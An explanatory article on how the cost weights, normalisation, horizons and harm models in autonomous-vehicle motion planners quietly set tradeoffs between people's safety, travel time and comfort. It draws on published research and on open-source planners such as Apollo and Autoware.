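# How value tradeoffs get buried in the cost functions of robot motion planners

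## How a motion planner chooses a path and why that spreads risk

A motion planner is the software that decides, several times a second, which path a self-driving car or mobile robot follows next and at what speed. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists manoeuvres in dense traffic and tool movements inside a patient's body among the uses of motion planning. In a common design, the software generates many possible paths, scores each one and picks the one with the lowest score. The score adds up different things, such as seconds lost, hard braking and danger to people nearby, so somebody has to decide how much each counts. Whoever sets these weights makes a judgement about other people's safety, even if it looks like setting a routine engineering parameter at the time.

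### One planning cycle

The cycle starts with perception. In a car, software uses data from cameras and other sensors to list the type, position and speed of each object around the ego vehicle (the vehicle whose planner is under discussion). Much of this is estimated. In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, Goodall (2016) imagines a car that must either switch lanes or stay in its lane. Its software gives a 90% probability that there is a pedestrian on the pavement ahead, 70% that she will run into the road and 98% that the blind spot is clear.

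A motion planner needs a forecast of what other road users will do. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) uses a neural network that predicts the most likely path for each road user, with a bell-shaped spread of probability around it.

Next the planner generates candidate trajectories, which are planned paths with timing, usually covering the next few seconds. It can do this by drawing random control commands clustered around a reference command and simulating where each would take the vehicle, as *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026) describes.

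Many of these candidates violate a hard constraint, a condition that a trajectory must meet whatever its other merits, and the planner discards them. Some constraints are physical, such as the limit on how sharply a car can turn. Others concern collisions. The planner in *Safe planning and control under uncertainty for self-driving* (2020) compares the vehicle's position at each instant, say 0.1 seconds ahead, with the predicted position of every obstacle at that instant, and discards the trajectory if the two overlap. In *An Autonomous Driving Framework for Long-term Decision-making and Short-term Trajectory Planning* (2020), a trajectory fails if it comes within a fixed collision radius of a predicted obstacle. Someone chose that radius, and a larger one rules out more trajectories.

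What survives goes to the cost function, the formula that gives each candidate a score. The terms vary from planner to planner. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) has one each for path length, smoothness, clearance from obstacles and areas that traffic rules prohibit. The formula in *Safe planning and control under uncertainty for self-driving* ends in this line:

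C = k_lat · C_lat + k_lon · C_lon + k_obs · s_obs

C_lat and C_lon are the terms for sideways and forward motion, each itself a weighted sum, and s_obs is the obstacle term. Each k is a cost weight, which multiplies one term and so sets how much that term matters relative to the others. The full formula has eight weights. *RACP* (2024), which describes the same sequence of sampling, pruning and scoring, calls its cost function "user-defined". That is accurate because the mathematics doesn't fix the weights.

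The vehicle then starts along the lowest-cost trajectory but drives only the first part of it before the planner repeats the cycle with new sensor data and replaces the plan.

Simple cost functions measure danger by distance from obstacles. More elaborate ones calculate collision risk, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm expected from it. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp rate harm on a scale from 0 to 1, so a one-in-10,000 chance of a collision with harm 0.6 gives a collision risk of 0.00006.

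Goodall reprints a worked example from a 2015 Google patent. A self-driving car is waiting behind a large truck that hides the traffic light. Moving into the left lane would give it a better view, at some risk. The patent assigns each possible bad outcome a penalty, calculated by multiplying its magnitude by its probability. Hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, so its penalty is 1. Losing a camera's view has a magnitude of only 10 but a probability of 10%, so its penalty is also 1. Interfering with a planned right turn has a penalty of 50. The penalties for all four kinds of collision in the list add up to 6.5, so the inconvenience of a spoiled turn outweighs them several times over. Goodall cautions that the magnitudes are examples and may not match any system in use, but they illustrate how easily such a list can end up comparing a pedestrian with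 a camera angle.

### Why no planner can insist on zero risk

A planner that discarded every trajectory with any collision risk would hardly ever move, so it has to weigh the risks instead.

Researchers who encountered this difficulty in robots that drive among pedestrians call it the freezing robot problem. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (Sun, Trautman and Murphey, 2024) quotes the original 2010 definition: once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner finds that "all forward paths are unsafe, and the robot freezes in place", or makes needless evasive movements. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains one mechanism. The software draws a cautious zone around each person's possible future positions. Each zone is reasonable by itself, but together they cover the floor. *Beyond Omakase* (2025), a study of guide robots for blind people, still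 considers freezing unsolved and attributes it to designers prioritizing safety, which enlarges the zones.

Some freezing comes from poor modelling, and better models fix it. People in a crowd make room for one another, and a planner that ignores this finds fewer gaps than there are. *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* reported tests in 2013 in which a simple reactive planner failed once the crowd was denser than 0.55 people per square metre, while a planner that modelled cooperation did about as well as human remote operators at close to 1 person per square metre. A planner without the cooperation model behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Sun and colleagues argue that milder forms of freezing appear well before a robot stops completely, as when a self-driving car creeps across an intersection. In their example, a robot and a pedestrian meet at a door wide enough for both.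 The robot's software predicts the pedestrian's path before it plans the robot's, so it leaves out the room she would have made, and the robot dodges unnecessarily. This is a single illustrative case, but it is consistent with the crowd results.

So the amount of risk a planner has to tolerate depends partly on how well it predicts, but on a road, prediction cannot reduce that risk to zero. Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, notes that a passenger car at 100 km/h needs three seconds to stop and a loaded tractor-trailer eight. To guarantee safety, a planner would have to predict correctly what everyone nearby will do for that long. Goodall describes a driver who approaches a stopped queue at speed and slips into a turning lane at the last moment. Until then, the manoeuvre looks exactly like the start of a rear-end crash. A car designed to rule out every crash would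 have to take evasive action against such drivers several times a day, which is itself dangerous. Stopping would not remove the risk either, because a stationary car on a fast road is a hazard to the traffic behind it.

### Overtaking a cyclist

When some risk is unavoidable, the planner's choice of path also determines who bears it. Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road while another car approaches from the other direction. Three candidate trajectories satisfy the hard constraints. The figures below, invented for illustration, give each person's collision risk in millionths on the 0-to-1 harm scale.

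| Candidate | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Ego vehicle's passenger | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 2 | 0 | 1 | 10 seconds |
| Pass within the lane | 60 | 1 | 1 | none |
| Pass over the centre line | 6 | 20 | 20 | none |

Moving left removes most of the danger to the cyclist but shifts some of it to the oncoming driver and the passenger. If the cost function sums everyone's risk and adds 1 for each second of delay, staying behind scores 13, the close pass 62 and the wide pass 46, so the car waits. If it adds 5 per second instead, waiting scores 53 and the car takes the wide pass. If it keeps that delay penalty but counts only the passenger's risk, the close pass scores 1, lower than both alternatives, and the car passes close to the cyclist.

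No one crashes in any of these versions, and in nearly every real case no one would. It is still a choice about people, because the planner repeats it with every cyclist the car encounters, and a manufacturer may install the same planner in a whole fleet. Goodall's 2016 paper illustrates this with another Google patent, in which a self-driving car in the middle lane of a freeway shifts away from a large truck on one side and towards a small car on the other. He argues that over millions of miles, small-car drivers would have slightly more crashes than truck drivers, without anyone having agreed to it.

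Goodall thinks that shift is meant to maximise overall safety. Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Driving Ethics*, read the same patent as a way for the car to reduce its own exposure. An observer who sees only the car's position in its lane cannot tell whether the shift is meant to protect everyone or the customer.

A trajectory's risk distribution is how its collision risk is divided among the people affected. It matters most for vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, who have no vehicle body around them. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), a report by an expert group that advised the European Commission, suggested that if cyclists suffer a disproportionate share of the harm on the roads, self-driving cars might slow down near them or give them more space, even if that leaves less space for others.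 The report added the condition that total harm to those others must not rise. In the overtaking case, the wide pass may fail this condition because it protects the cyclist by endangering the oncoming driver. Waiting easily meets it but takes more of the passenger's time.

### From trolley dilemmas to everyday risk

For years, public discussion of the ethics of self-driving cars centered on a much more dramatic choice, the trolley problem. In the original version, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967, a runaway tram is heading for five people but could be steered onto a side track, where it would kill one. In the car version, a child runs into the road in front of a tunnel, and the car must either hit the child or swerve into the tunnel wall and kill its occupant.

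Goodall's 2014 chapter answers nine criticisms of research on the ethics of automated driving, including the objection that crashes involving moral dilemmas are rare. He replies that ethical questions arise long before a crash: "Any activity that transfers risk from one person to another involves ethics". One of his examples is crossing the centre line to give a cyclist room. Two years later he argued that the trolley problem had become a liability because critics could dismiss the whole subject by attacking one implausible scenario. Meanwhile, he argued, the decisions that software routinely makes went unexamined, such as where to drive within the lane, how much room to leave a pedestrian and how closely to follow another vehicle.

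*The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2019) recast the trolley dilemma as a statistical one. As Geisslinger and colleagues summarise the argument in their 2021 paper, a self-driving car's driving implicitly decides who runs a greater risk of being the victim, rather than picking a person to sacrifice. Bull bars, the rigid frames on the front of some vehicles, are a precedent. Studies found that they increase the danger to vulnerable road users, and the European Union banned them. A planner can also shift risk onto these road users, but a regulator will find it much harder to inspect than a steel frame. Geisslinger and colleagues also object that the trolley problem treats deaths as certain, allows two options where a car has a continuous range of trajectories, and often leaves out how the situation arose, which bears on who is responsible.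 They went on to write risk distribution into a cost function.

Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, defends the use of trolley cases. He compares them to the ideal gas law, which physicists use to understand real gases even though no ideal gas exists. On the point about uncertainty, he argues that a planner that weighs outcomes by their probability first needs a measure of how bad each outcome is, and that simplified cases help to work out what belongs in that measure. In one of his cases, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd of pedestrians. A self-driving car could brake and let the crash happen, or ram the motorcyclist and save the pedestrians. If only harm counted, ramming would be obligatory. Keeling thinks braking is permissible, and concludes that the difference between doing harm and allowing it also counts.

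Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, denies that dilemmas must assume certainty. In his cliffside case, a bus with 31 people aboard has strayed into a self-driving car's lane. If the car carries on, the bus has about a 90% chance of going over the edge; if the car steers into the rock wall, its one occupant has about a 10% chance of dying. The debate continues in a recent book, reviewed by Hölzer (2025) in *Enter Technico*, arguing that the public has to decide whom a car should save.

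Keeling and Goodall disagree less than their titles suggest. Keeling concedes that trolley cases make poor inputs for crash software, which would need information that no car has. He defends them as tests of what a cost function ought to count, which is compatible with Goodall's view that cost functions weigh these things throughout ordinary driving. The Commission's expert group took a similar view. It treated dilemmas "as a limit case of risk management", partly because it is hard to say when ordinary driving becomes a dilemma.

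Geisslinger and colleagues tested their own formula on a choice between hitting one person and hitting five. With the probability of collision set to 1 and each death counted as a harm of 1, the total risk is 1 for hitting one person and 5 for hitting five, so a planner that minimises the total hits the one. They then replaced the five deaths with five injuries, each with a harm of 0.2. Both totals are then 1, so the planner ranks killing one person and injuring five equally. On a real road, two risks would almost never be exactly equal, so the formula's judgement that five such injuries equal one death could go unnoticed for a long time.

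## Cost weights as exchange rates between safety, speed and comfort

A cost function that adds up delay, discomfort and danger puts a price on each in terms of the others. The simplest case has one term for delay and one for the probability of a collision:

C = w_t · t + w_p · p

Here t is the delay in seconds, p is the collision probability, and w_t and w_p are their cost weights. Suppose one trajectory is Δt seconds faster than another but raises the collision probability by Δp. The planner picks the faster one whenever w_p · Δp is smaller than w_t · Δt. Rearranged, the condition is:

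Δp / Δt < w_t / w_p

The ratio on the right is the implied exchange rate, the amount of extra risk the planner accepts for each second saved. Multiplying both weights by ten would change the scores but not the planner's decisions, because the ratio stays the same.

### The price of passing a cyclist

Suppose a motion planner gives delay a weight of 1 per second and collision probability a weight of 10,000, and the car is stuck behind a cyclist. Passing closely saves 4 seconds and adds 0.0002 to the collision probability. The added risk raises the total cost by 10,000 × 0.0002 = 2 and the saved time lowers it by 4, so the car passes.

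At these weights, the planner accepts up to one expected collision per 10,000 seconds saved, or just under three hours. 5,000 passes like this one would cause one expected collision and save 20,000 seconds, twice the minimum the planner requires. The car waits only if the weight on collision probability exceeds 20,000.

Collision probabilities are tiny, so the weight on collisons has to be huge before it has much effect. An engineer could easily choose a weight of 10,000 for collisions and 1 for each second of travel time, believing that this gives safety overwhelming priority. For each expected collision to count as much as a full year of travel time, the collision weight would have to be about 31.5 million. The planner would then reject a maneuver that saved 4 seconds but added a one-in-seven-million risk of collision, and a planner that strict would soon run into the freezing problem.

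The same applies to comfort. If the formula also adds 0.5 for each episode of hard braking, the planner will accept an extra collision probability of up to 0.00005 to avoid one, or one expected collision per 20,000 hard stops avoided. Weighting braking and collisions each against delay also sets the tradeoff between them, even if nobody compares the two directly.

Weighted sums can rule out some compromises, whatever the weights. Suppose the car could also pass the cyclist more slowly and with more room, losing 2.5 seconds and adding 0.0001 to the collision probability. This option scores better than waiting only if the weight on collision probability is below 15,000, and better than the close pass only if the weight is above 25,000, so the planner never chooses it. Many people might prefer the slower pass, but an engineer who raises the weight will only see the car switch from passing closely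 to waiting.

Trading safety for speed is common. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that a town's speed limit already weighs risk against the flow of traffic. But a speed limit is posted on a sign, and a public authority is accountable for it. Economists also put a value on safety, usually in money and with an argument for the figure.

### Technical settings that change the price

The weights are only part of the price. Several other settings can raise or lower it while the weights stay the same.

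The simplest way to change a tradeoff by accident is to change the units. If a programmer starts measuring delay in minutes and leaves its weight at 1, each second adds one-sixtieth as much to the total cost, and the car waits behind the cyclist. Such mistakes are easy to make when the terms have no common unit. *Understanding the Default dwa_local_planner Parameters*, a question on a forum for users of the Robot Operating System (ROS), discusses a mobile robot planner with default weights of 32 for distance from the intended path, 24 for distance from the goal and 0.01 for obstacles. The question quotes the documented formula, which measures the distances in metres and the obstacle cost on a scale from 0 to 254. The obstacle term can therefore never exceed 2.54, which is the same as ending up about 8 centimetres further from the path. A planner can still rule out actual contact with a separate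 check, but coming close to an obstacle adds very little to the total cost. In *On-Road Trajectory Planning for General Autonomous Driving with Enhanced Tunability*, Gu, Dolan and Lee (2014) warned about adding up terms without common units and preferred parameters with a physical meaning.

Engineers often deal with mismatched units by normalising, or rescaling each term to a common range. One way is to give the best candidate 0 and the worst 1 on every term. Suppose the weights are then 1 for delay and 2 for collision probability, and the only candidates are waiting and the close pass. Waiting scores 1 and the close pass 2, so the car waits. If the list also includes a reckless trajectory with a collision probability of 0.002, ten times that of the close pass, the close pass drops to 0.1 on the risk scale and scores 0.2, so the car passes. The close pass is as dangerous to the cyclist as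 before, but its score has fallen because a more dangerous candidate was added.

Autoware, an open-source self-driving software package, has a component that scores trajectories by a weighted sum. According to the Autoware Foundation's *autoware_trajectory_ranker*, the component normalises the scores across the candidates and uses a configured "maximum expected value" for each measure. If scores are divided by this maximum, it acts as a second weight, and doubling it halves the measure's effective weight.

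Normalising by the number of people has a similar effect. Geisslinger and colleagues divide the summed risk in their overall risk term by the number of road users detected, so that the term has the same range on a crowded street as on an empty one. The reason is sensible, but the division also means that if nine people who are in no danger come into view, the cyclist's risk counts a tenth as much in that term as when she was alone. Their formula has other terms that don't shrink this way.

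The planning horizon is the length of time a trajectory covers, and danger beyond it adds nothing to the trajectory's cost. Autoware's ranker checks 16 points half a second apart, so its horizon is 7.5 seconds. Nav2, a navigation package for mobile robots, has a default of 56 steps of 0.05 seconds, or 2.8 seconds. For a robot with a default top speed of half a metre per second, that covers 1.4 metres and may well be enough. A car that pulled out to overtake with the same horizon would not account for an oncoming vehicle it was due to meet in five seconds. A short horizon can also leave out benefits, such as time saved later, so shortening it doesn't always lead to riskier trajectories.

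The tradeoff also depends on how the planner combines risks from different moments within its horizon. Geisslinger and colleagues score each trajectory by its highest risk at any moment, because the chances of hitting the same person at successive moments are not independent, so adding them would count some of the danger twice. But this means that driving alongside a cyclist for five seconds gets the same risk score as passing her in one, if the peak risk is the same.

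Other planners give later moments less weight. Autoware's ranker multiplies its measures by weights that decay exponentially with time, and a user can set the decay separately for each measure. Suppose collision risk loses a fifth of its weight with every half-second step. A collision three seconds ahead then counts about a quarter as much as one now, so a nominal weight of 10,000 falls to roughly 2,600. If the time saved isn't discounted, the planner accepts one expected collision for every 44 minutes saved, instead of one for about every three hours.

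There are two decent arguments for discounting future danger. Forecasts get less accurate further ahead, and the car will have replanned many times before a danger three seconds away arrives. The second argument holds only if the car can still back out, which is not always the case. In the Autoware Foundation's *Avoidance module for static objects*, which plans paths around stopped vehicles and people, the car can yield to other traffic only before it starts to move over. If a vehicle approaches after that, the module neither reverses the path nor inserts a stop, and the documentation leaves that case to a future module or a human operator. Danger that would arrive after the car can no longer back out should therefore get full weight when the manoeuvre is chosen.

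The shape of a penalty matters as much as its size. The ROS documentation for the Nav2 planner lists both a weight and a power for a cost term, so a user can switch between a linear and a squared penalty by changing one digit. With a linear penalty, every second of delay adds the same amount. With a squared penalty, going from 10 to 11 seconds of delay adds 21 times as much as the first second did. At that point, with a risk weight of 10,000, the planner would accept one expected collision per eight minutes saved. Squaring the risk term instead would reduce the penalty for the close pass from 2 to 0.0004, because squaring a small probability makes it much smaller.

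The exchange rate between safety and other goals is harder to work out when distance from obstacles stands in for risk. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) lists twelve ordinary cost terms, including acceleration, energy use and path length, and only the distance to obstacles bears directly on the safety of people outside the car. Distance is easy to measure and needs no forecast of injuries. But a metre of clearance at walking pace is much safer than a metre at 60 km/h, and a formula based only on distance assigns the same cost to both. The weight then sets an exchange rate per metre of clearance, which nobody can convert into a rate per collision without knowing how clearance, speed and danger are related.

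Finally, whatever the designer leaves out has a weight of zero. The Autoware Foundation's *Path Sampler* describes an older Autoware component that discards trajectories that hit a static obstacle and ranks the rest by curvature, length and distance from the reference path. A trajectory that misses a person standing still by five centimetres can therefore score as well as one that misses him by two metres. The newer ranker uses time to collision, distance travelled, sideways acceleration, jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes), deviation from the preferred lane and steadiness of steering. None of the six covers a cyclist's fright at a close pass or the delay to drivers behind. Designers can account for such interests elsewhere. For example, Autoware's avoidance module keeps the car from straddling two lanes at a red light, and the stated reason is the inconvenience to other vehicles.

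### Default weights in published planners

Most companies keep their cost functions private, but a few planners are open to inspection. Baidu, the Chinese technology company, publishes its self-driving software under the name Apollo. One of its planners, the lattice planner, builds a grid of candidate trajectories and scores them. A developer's blog post, *Lattice Planner规划算法权重* ("Lattice planner algorithm weights"), reproduces these defaults from the source code without giving the Apollo version:

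| Term | Default weight |
|---|---|
| Forward travel | 10 |
| Sideways comfort | 10 |
| Collision | 5 |
| Sideways offset | 2 |
| Centripetal acceleration (the pull felt in a bend) | 1.5 |
| Forward jerk | 1 |

Apollo's weight for progress is twice its weight for avoiding collisions, but this doesn't mean that progress counts twice as much, because each weight multiplies a term with its own scale, and the list of weights doesn't include the scales. A passenger's comfort and other people's safety are terms in the same sum, so changing a single weight would change the exchange rate between them. The collision weight is the same whether the obstacle is a lorry or a child. Each weight in the code has a short label, such as "Weight of longitudinal collision cost", but no reason for its value.

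CommonRoad, from the Technical University of Munich, is a collection of benchmarks for comparing motion planners. The cost function in one of them, *KS2:SM1:ZAM_Urban-2_1:2020a*, has weights of 50 each for acceleration, steering angle, steering rate and orientation, 20 for deviation from the desired speed and 1 for distance from the lane centre. It has no term for obstacles, so among trajectories that avoid a crash, the score doesn't depend on how narrowly they avoid it. The available terms listed in CommonRoad's *Module costs* include distance to obstacles but not collision probability. The benchmark's weights were set to rank competition entries, not to control a car. CommonRoad's *Vehicle Models and Cost Functions* presents the cost function as one component of a benchmark, alongside the scenario and the vehicle model.

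Frenetix, an open-source planner from the same university, can run CommonRoad scenarios and does have a term for collision probability. The person who sets up the planner supplies that term's weight.

### Safety margins in Autoware

Autoware's ranker leaves its weights to a configuration file, but the documentation of the avoidance module has a full list of default safety margins, and these do differ by type of road user. The values below come from the development branch, in a copy that predates version 2.0. For each type there is a hard margin, which the planned path must keep, and a soft margin, which the module adds when there is space and shrinks when there isn't. The module also draws a buffer around the object, 0.5 metres for every identified type. Adding these up gives the gap between the car and the object:

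| Stopped road user or object | Minimum gap | Preferred gap |
|---|---|---|
| Parked car, lorry or bus | 1.2 m | 1.5 m |
| Pedestrian | 1.0 m | 1.7 m |
| Motorcycle | 1.0 m | 1.7 m |
| Bicycle | 0.8 m | 1.5 m |
| Car, lorry or bus that has stopped but not parked | 0.7 m | 1.0 m |
| Unidentified object | −0.1 m | 0.6 m |

When there is plenty of room, the car leaves the most space for pedestrians and motorcyclists. On a narrow street, it has to leave more space for a parked car than for a person standing at the roadside. Autoware Foundation's reason is that a parked car's door may open suddenly or someone may get out. That is a good reason, but a pedestrian can step into the road just as suddenly. The documentation doesn't explain the other margins, or why a cyclist's minimum is 20 centimetres smaller than a pedestrian's.

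The negative figure means the planned path may overlap the edge of an unidentified object's outline by 10 centimetres. The developers may have wanted to keep the car from swerving around false detections, which would be a reasonable aim. Other parts of Autoware can still stop the car, but this module gives a person much less room if the perception software fails to recognise them.

The margins apply only to stopped objects. A user can change a parameter to make the car overtake slow-moving cyclists, but the documentation warns that the module's logic does not support this and that safety "cannot be guaranteed". A separate module handles moving road users, but the Autoware Foundation's *Avoidance module for dynamic objects* describes it as still under development. The module for stopped objects also assumes that a pedestrian or cyclist within 2 metres of a crosswalk is crossing, and does not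 steer around them, because the car ought to stop. A developer wrote the 2-metre figure directly into the code "for now".

Some of the tradeoffs in this module are switches instead of numbers. One setting determines how the car slows down for an obstacle. Under "reliable", it brakes as hard as it needs to, which may be uncomfortable. Under "best_effort", the default, limits on deceleration and jerk keep the braking gentle, but according to the documentation, the car may be unable to stop behind the vehicle ahead. Another default lets the car pass immediately with a reduced soft margin instead of first slowing down to make room for the full one. Both defaults give up some safety margin for comfort or time, but someone who searched the code for weights would miss them.

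The origin of the margins is partly documented. In March 2024, the developer satoshi-ota (2024) proposed the current values for vehicles in *fix(avoidance): tune lateral margin params* and reported having "tuned" them in a test on public roads. The change produced the minimum gaps of 1.2 and 0.7 metres in the table. Adjusting values until the vehicle drives acceptably is common practice, including for the reward functions of learned planners, and it is better than guesswork. But a road test mostly shows whether the car gets past obstacles smoothly, and it would have to be extremely long to reveal how many people a margin of 0.7 metres would injure.

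### Why a deployed fleet may use other values

The people who run a vehicle are expected to change the default values. The Autoware Foundation's *Tuning planning*, part of the documentation for version 2.0, describes the changes for a small vehicle that drives at 15 km/h on a university campus. The team didn't want it to use the opposite lane, which left less room for getting past obstacles, so they cut the soft margin for cars from 0.5 to 0.3 metres. They also switched off avoidance manoeuvres for pedestrians because the campus had many of them. The vehicle no longer steers around people and relies instead on the modules that make it stop.

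Other changes made the vehicle more cautious. By default, the module that stops the car for obstacles responds only to objects the perception software has detected. The team made it respond to raw sensor points as well, which include obstacles the software misses, and doubled the sideways margin for those points to 0.6 metres. They also replaced the check on whether the vehicle stays within the road. The default version tests only the four corners of the vehicle's outline, so it can miss one side crossing the edge on a bend.

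One team changed the settings in both directions, for reasons specific to its site and vehicle. Anyone who knew only the defaults would have been wrong about how much room the vehicle leaves and whether it steers around pedestrians at all.

Defaults also change between versions. The Autoware Foundation's campus guide for version 1.8.0 cut the sideways margin from 1.0 to 0.5 metres, whereas the guide for 2.0 starts from 0.5. The module's own documentation already lists 0.3 as the default for cars. According to the foundation's *News*, version 2.0 came out on 2 November 2026 with a new planning architecture and end-to-end AI models, so a vehicle that runs it may not use the margins in the table. A company that builds on Apollo or Autoware can also replace the cost function, and has no general reason to publish the one it uses.

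## How estimates of collision probability and harm treat road users differently

A cost weight multiplies a number that another part of the software computes. If the risk estimate for a cyclist is half what it should be, the car drives as if an engineer had halved the weight on the cyclist's safety, but the configuration file won't show it. Such errors can affect some road users more than others, and a few of the differences are deliberate.

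### The chance of a collision

Geisslinger and colleagues use a neural network to predict other road users' movements. It takes in up to two seconds of a road user's past positions, the recent movements of others nearby and an image of the road layout. For each tenth of a second ahead, it outputs a two-dimensional bell curve of possible positions. The planner then adds up the probability that falls inside the ego vehicle's outline. To account for the other vehicle's length, it uses three curves, one each for the middle, front and rear.

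The width of the curve strongly affects the calculated probability of a collision. Suppose a car passes a cyclist with 1.5 metres between them, and consider only her sideways movement. If the curve has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the chance that she moves that far towards the car is about 0.13%. With a standard deviation of 0.75 metres it is 2.3%, or 17 times as high, which much more strongly favours a path that leaves her more room. Geisslinger suggests that this could help people who seldom appear in training data, since unfamiliar situations can produce wider curves. But if a cyclist is directly in the car's path, a wider curve lowers the calculated probability, because more of it falls outside the car's outline.

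In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) used the same network in their own planner. They found that it often predicted physically impossible movements and placed too much confidence in the first moments of its predictions. Whenever a prediction broke an acceleration limit, they replaced it with a simpler one that assumes constant speed and turn rate.

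Geisslinger acknowledges other shortcomings. The bell curves extend beyond the road, so they assign some probability to places where a vehicle could never be and too little to places where it could. As a result, the planner underestimates the chance of a collision. The estimate also covers only uncertainty about where people will go next, and assumes that the sensors have detected everyone and located them correctly.

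### The harm if it happens

The planner multiplies each moment's collision probability by the estimated harm and keeps the highest result. The harm estimate starts from the sudden change of speed, Δv, that a crash would cause. For road user A in a collision with road user B, the formula is:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 · v_A · v_B · cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. The square root is the speed of A relative to B. The fraction in front splits that speed between them according to mass, so the heavier B is compared with A, the more A's velocity changes.

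If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) collides with a cyclist crossing its path at right angles at 5 metres per second, their relative speed is √(10² + 5²), or 11.2 metres per second. The cyclist and her bicycle together weigh 90 kg, so her velocity changes by 1,500/1,590 of the relative speed, or 10.5 metres per second. The car's velocity changes by 90/1,590 of the relative speed, or 0.6 metres per second.

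A second formula converts the speed change into harm:

H = 1 / (1 + exp(c_0 − c_1 · Δv − c_area))

This is a logistic curve, so harm is low for small speed changes, then rises steeply and levels off towards 1. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to crash records from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. They used separate fits for people without a vehicle body around them and for vehicle occupants, whose harm also depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. At the same speed change, the curve for unprotected people is higher. The cyclist is therefore worse off both because her speed changes almost 17 times as much as the car's and because she has no bodywork to absorb the impact.

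Suppose the curves give a harm of 0.3 for the cyclist and 0.003 for the car's occupant (invented figures), and the probability of this collision is one in 10,000. The expected harm is 0.0000303 if the planner includes both people, but 0.0000003 if it includes only the car's occupant. With the same cost weights, the second planner would accept about 100 times as many such crashes for each hour saved. An engineer could produce this result without assigning cyclists a low value, just by setting out to minimise injuries to the company's customers.

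The curve is also least accurate for these occupants. A logistic curve never reaches zero, so it assigns some harm even to a crash that changes nobody's speed. Geisslinger considers this unimportant because two stationary objects don't collide. But a car that hits a cyclist barely changes speed, so the model probably overstates the danger to the people inside.

The harm a driver is likely to suffer in a collision also depends on the masses of the vehicles. If a 2,500 kg SUV and a 1,000 kg small car collide head-on at 10 metres per second each, the small car's speed changes by 14.3 metres per second and the SUV's by 5.7. A planner that prioritizes its own occupants' safety can therefore expose other people to more risk when its vehicle is heavier.

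### What the harm model leaves out

H is the probability of an injury rated MAIS3+, meaning that the person's worst injury is at least a 3, or "serious", on a standard medical scale from 1 to 6. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately avoided deciding whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. In practice, their measure counts death, lifelong disability and a broken thigh bone equally, because all three are rated at least serious. A crash certain to cause any of these has a harm of 1. A fairly gentle crash that would probably cause only a broken wrist scores low, because it seldom causes anything worse.

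The model also leaves out age, sex and quality of life, in line with ethics committees' recommendations and the law in many countries. It gives property damage no weight because personal injury has clear priority.

Leaving out age keeps the planner from ranking a child's life above a pensioner's, but it also means the planner will tend to underestimate the harm to frail older people. The same impact is more likely to seriously injure a frail 80-year-old than a healthy 30-year-old, and the planner uses one curve to estimate harm to all unprotected people.

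*VLM-VPI* (2026) describes a controller that uses age to decide how cautious the car should be. It applies a safety factor of 1.4 for children and 1.2 for older people, based on research into their higher risk in traffic. In tests with a factor of 1 for everyone, there were 10 conflicts with children and 11 with older people in which a collision was less than two seconds away. The age-based factors reduced these to 4 and 5. There were 2 such conflicts with other adults. The counts are small, but they suggest that treating everyone alike leaves children and older people in more danger. Extra caution usually delays the passenger, which is easier to defend than a formula that values one person's injury above another's. The method requires the software to recognise age correctly.

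A car has no way to measure how many people are in another vehicle or where they sit, so its planner's harm model can't take this into account. The bus with 31 people aboard in Berkey's cliffside case would probably get a lower harm value than a small car with only a driver, because the bus is heavier.

The crash data were also biased. When Geisslinger fitted the curve by point of impact, a hit on the driver's side came out worse than the same hit on the passenger side, because every moving car in the records had a driver but many had an empty passenger seat. A planner using this curve would have been slightly biased toward hitting cars on the passenger side. Geisslinger corrected this by making the two sides symmetrical. The uncorrected curve was arguably the better forecast, since on average fewer people do get hurt on the passenger side. Giving up a little accuracy so that a passenger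 counts as much as a driver seems right, but it is a value judgement.

### Risk from the other road user's side

Geisslinger's planner assigns a risk to every road user it detects, but it calculates each one from the automated car's point of view. Tolksdorf and colleagues argue that the risk can be quite different when calculated from another road user's point of view. In one of their examples, an automated car overtakes through a slower vehicle's blind spot and cuts in ahead. Its sensors have measured the gap accurately, so its planner calculates a low risk. The people in the slower vehicle have no warning and may feel they are in considerable danger.

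Geisslinger's planner has been criticised for ignoring differences between road users in what each can foresee and how badly each would be hurt. The criticism is fair about foresight but too harsh about injury, because the planner's speed-change formula gives very different results for a car and a cyclist.

Their own planner estimates the risk of each possible collision from the viewpoints of the ego vehicle and the other road user, and can run with any of three risk costs. The egoistic cost includes only the risk from the ego vehicle's viewpoint, the altruistic cost includes only the risk from the other road users' viewpoints, and the collective cost is the average of the two. The planner adds the selected cost to penalties for straying from the planned route or speed, getting too close to the edge of the road and controlling the vehicle abruptly.

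Tolksdorf and colleagues tested the planner in 683 simulated scenarios from the CommonRoad collection: 547 at T-junctions, 71 with merging traffic and 65 recorded on a US highway. They ran each scenario once with the egoistic cost and three times with each of the other two costs, assuming in turn that other road users had low, moderate and high uncertainty about what the car would do next.

In one T-junction scenario, the egoistic car turned left before an approaching vehicle reached the junction, while the collective and altruistic cars stopped to let it pass. In a merging scenario, the collective car accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers' uncertainty was low, but slowed down and took a larger gap further back when that uncertainty was moderate or high.

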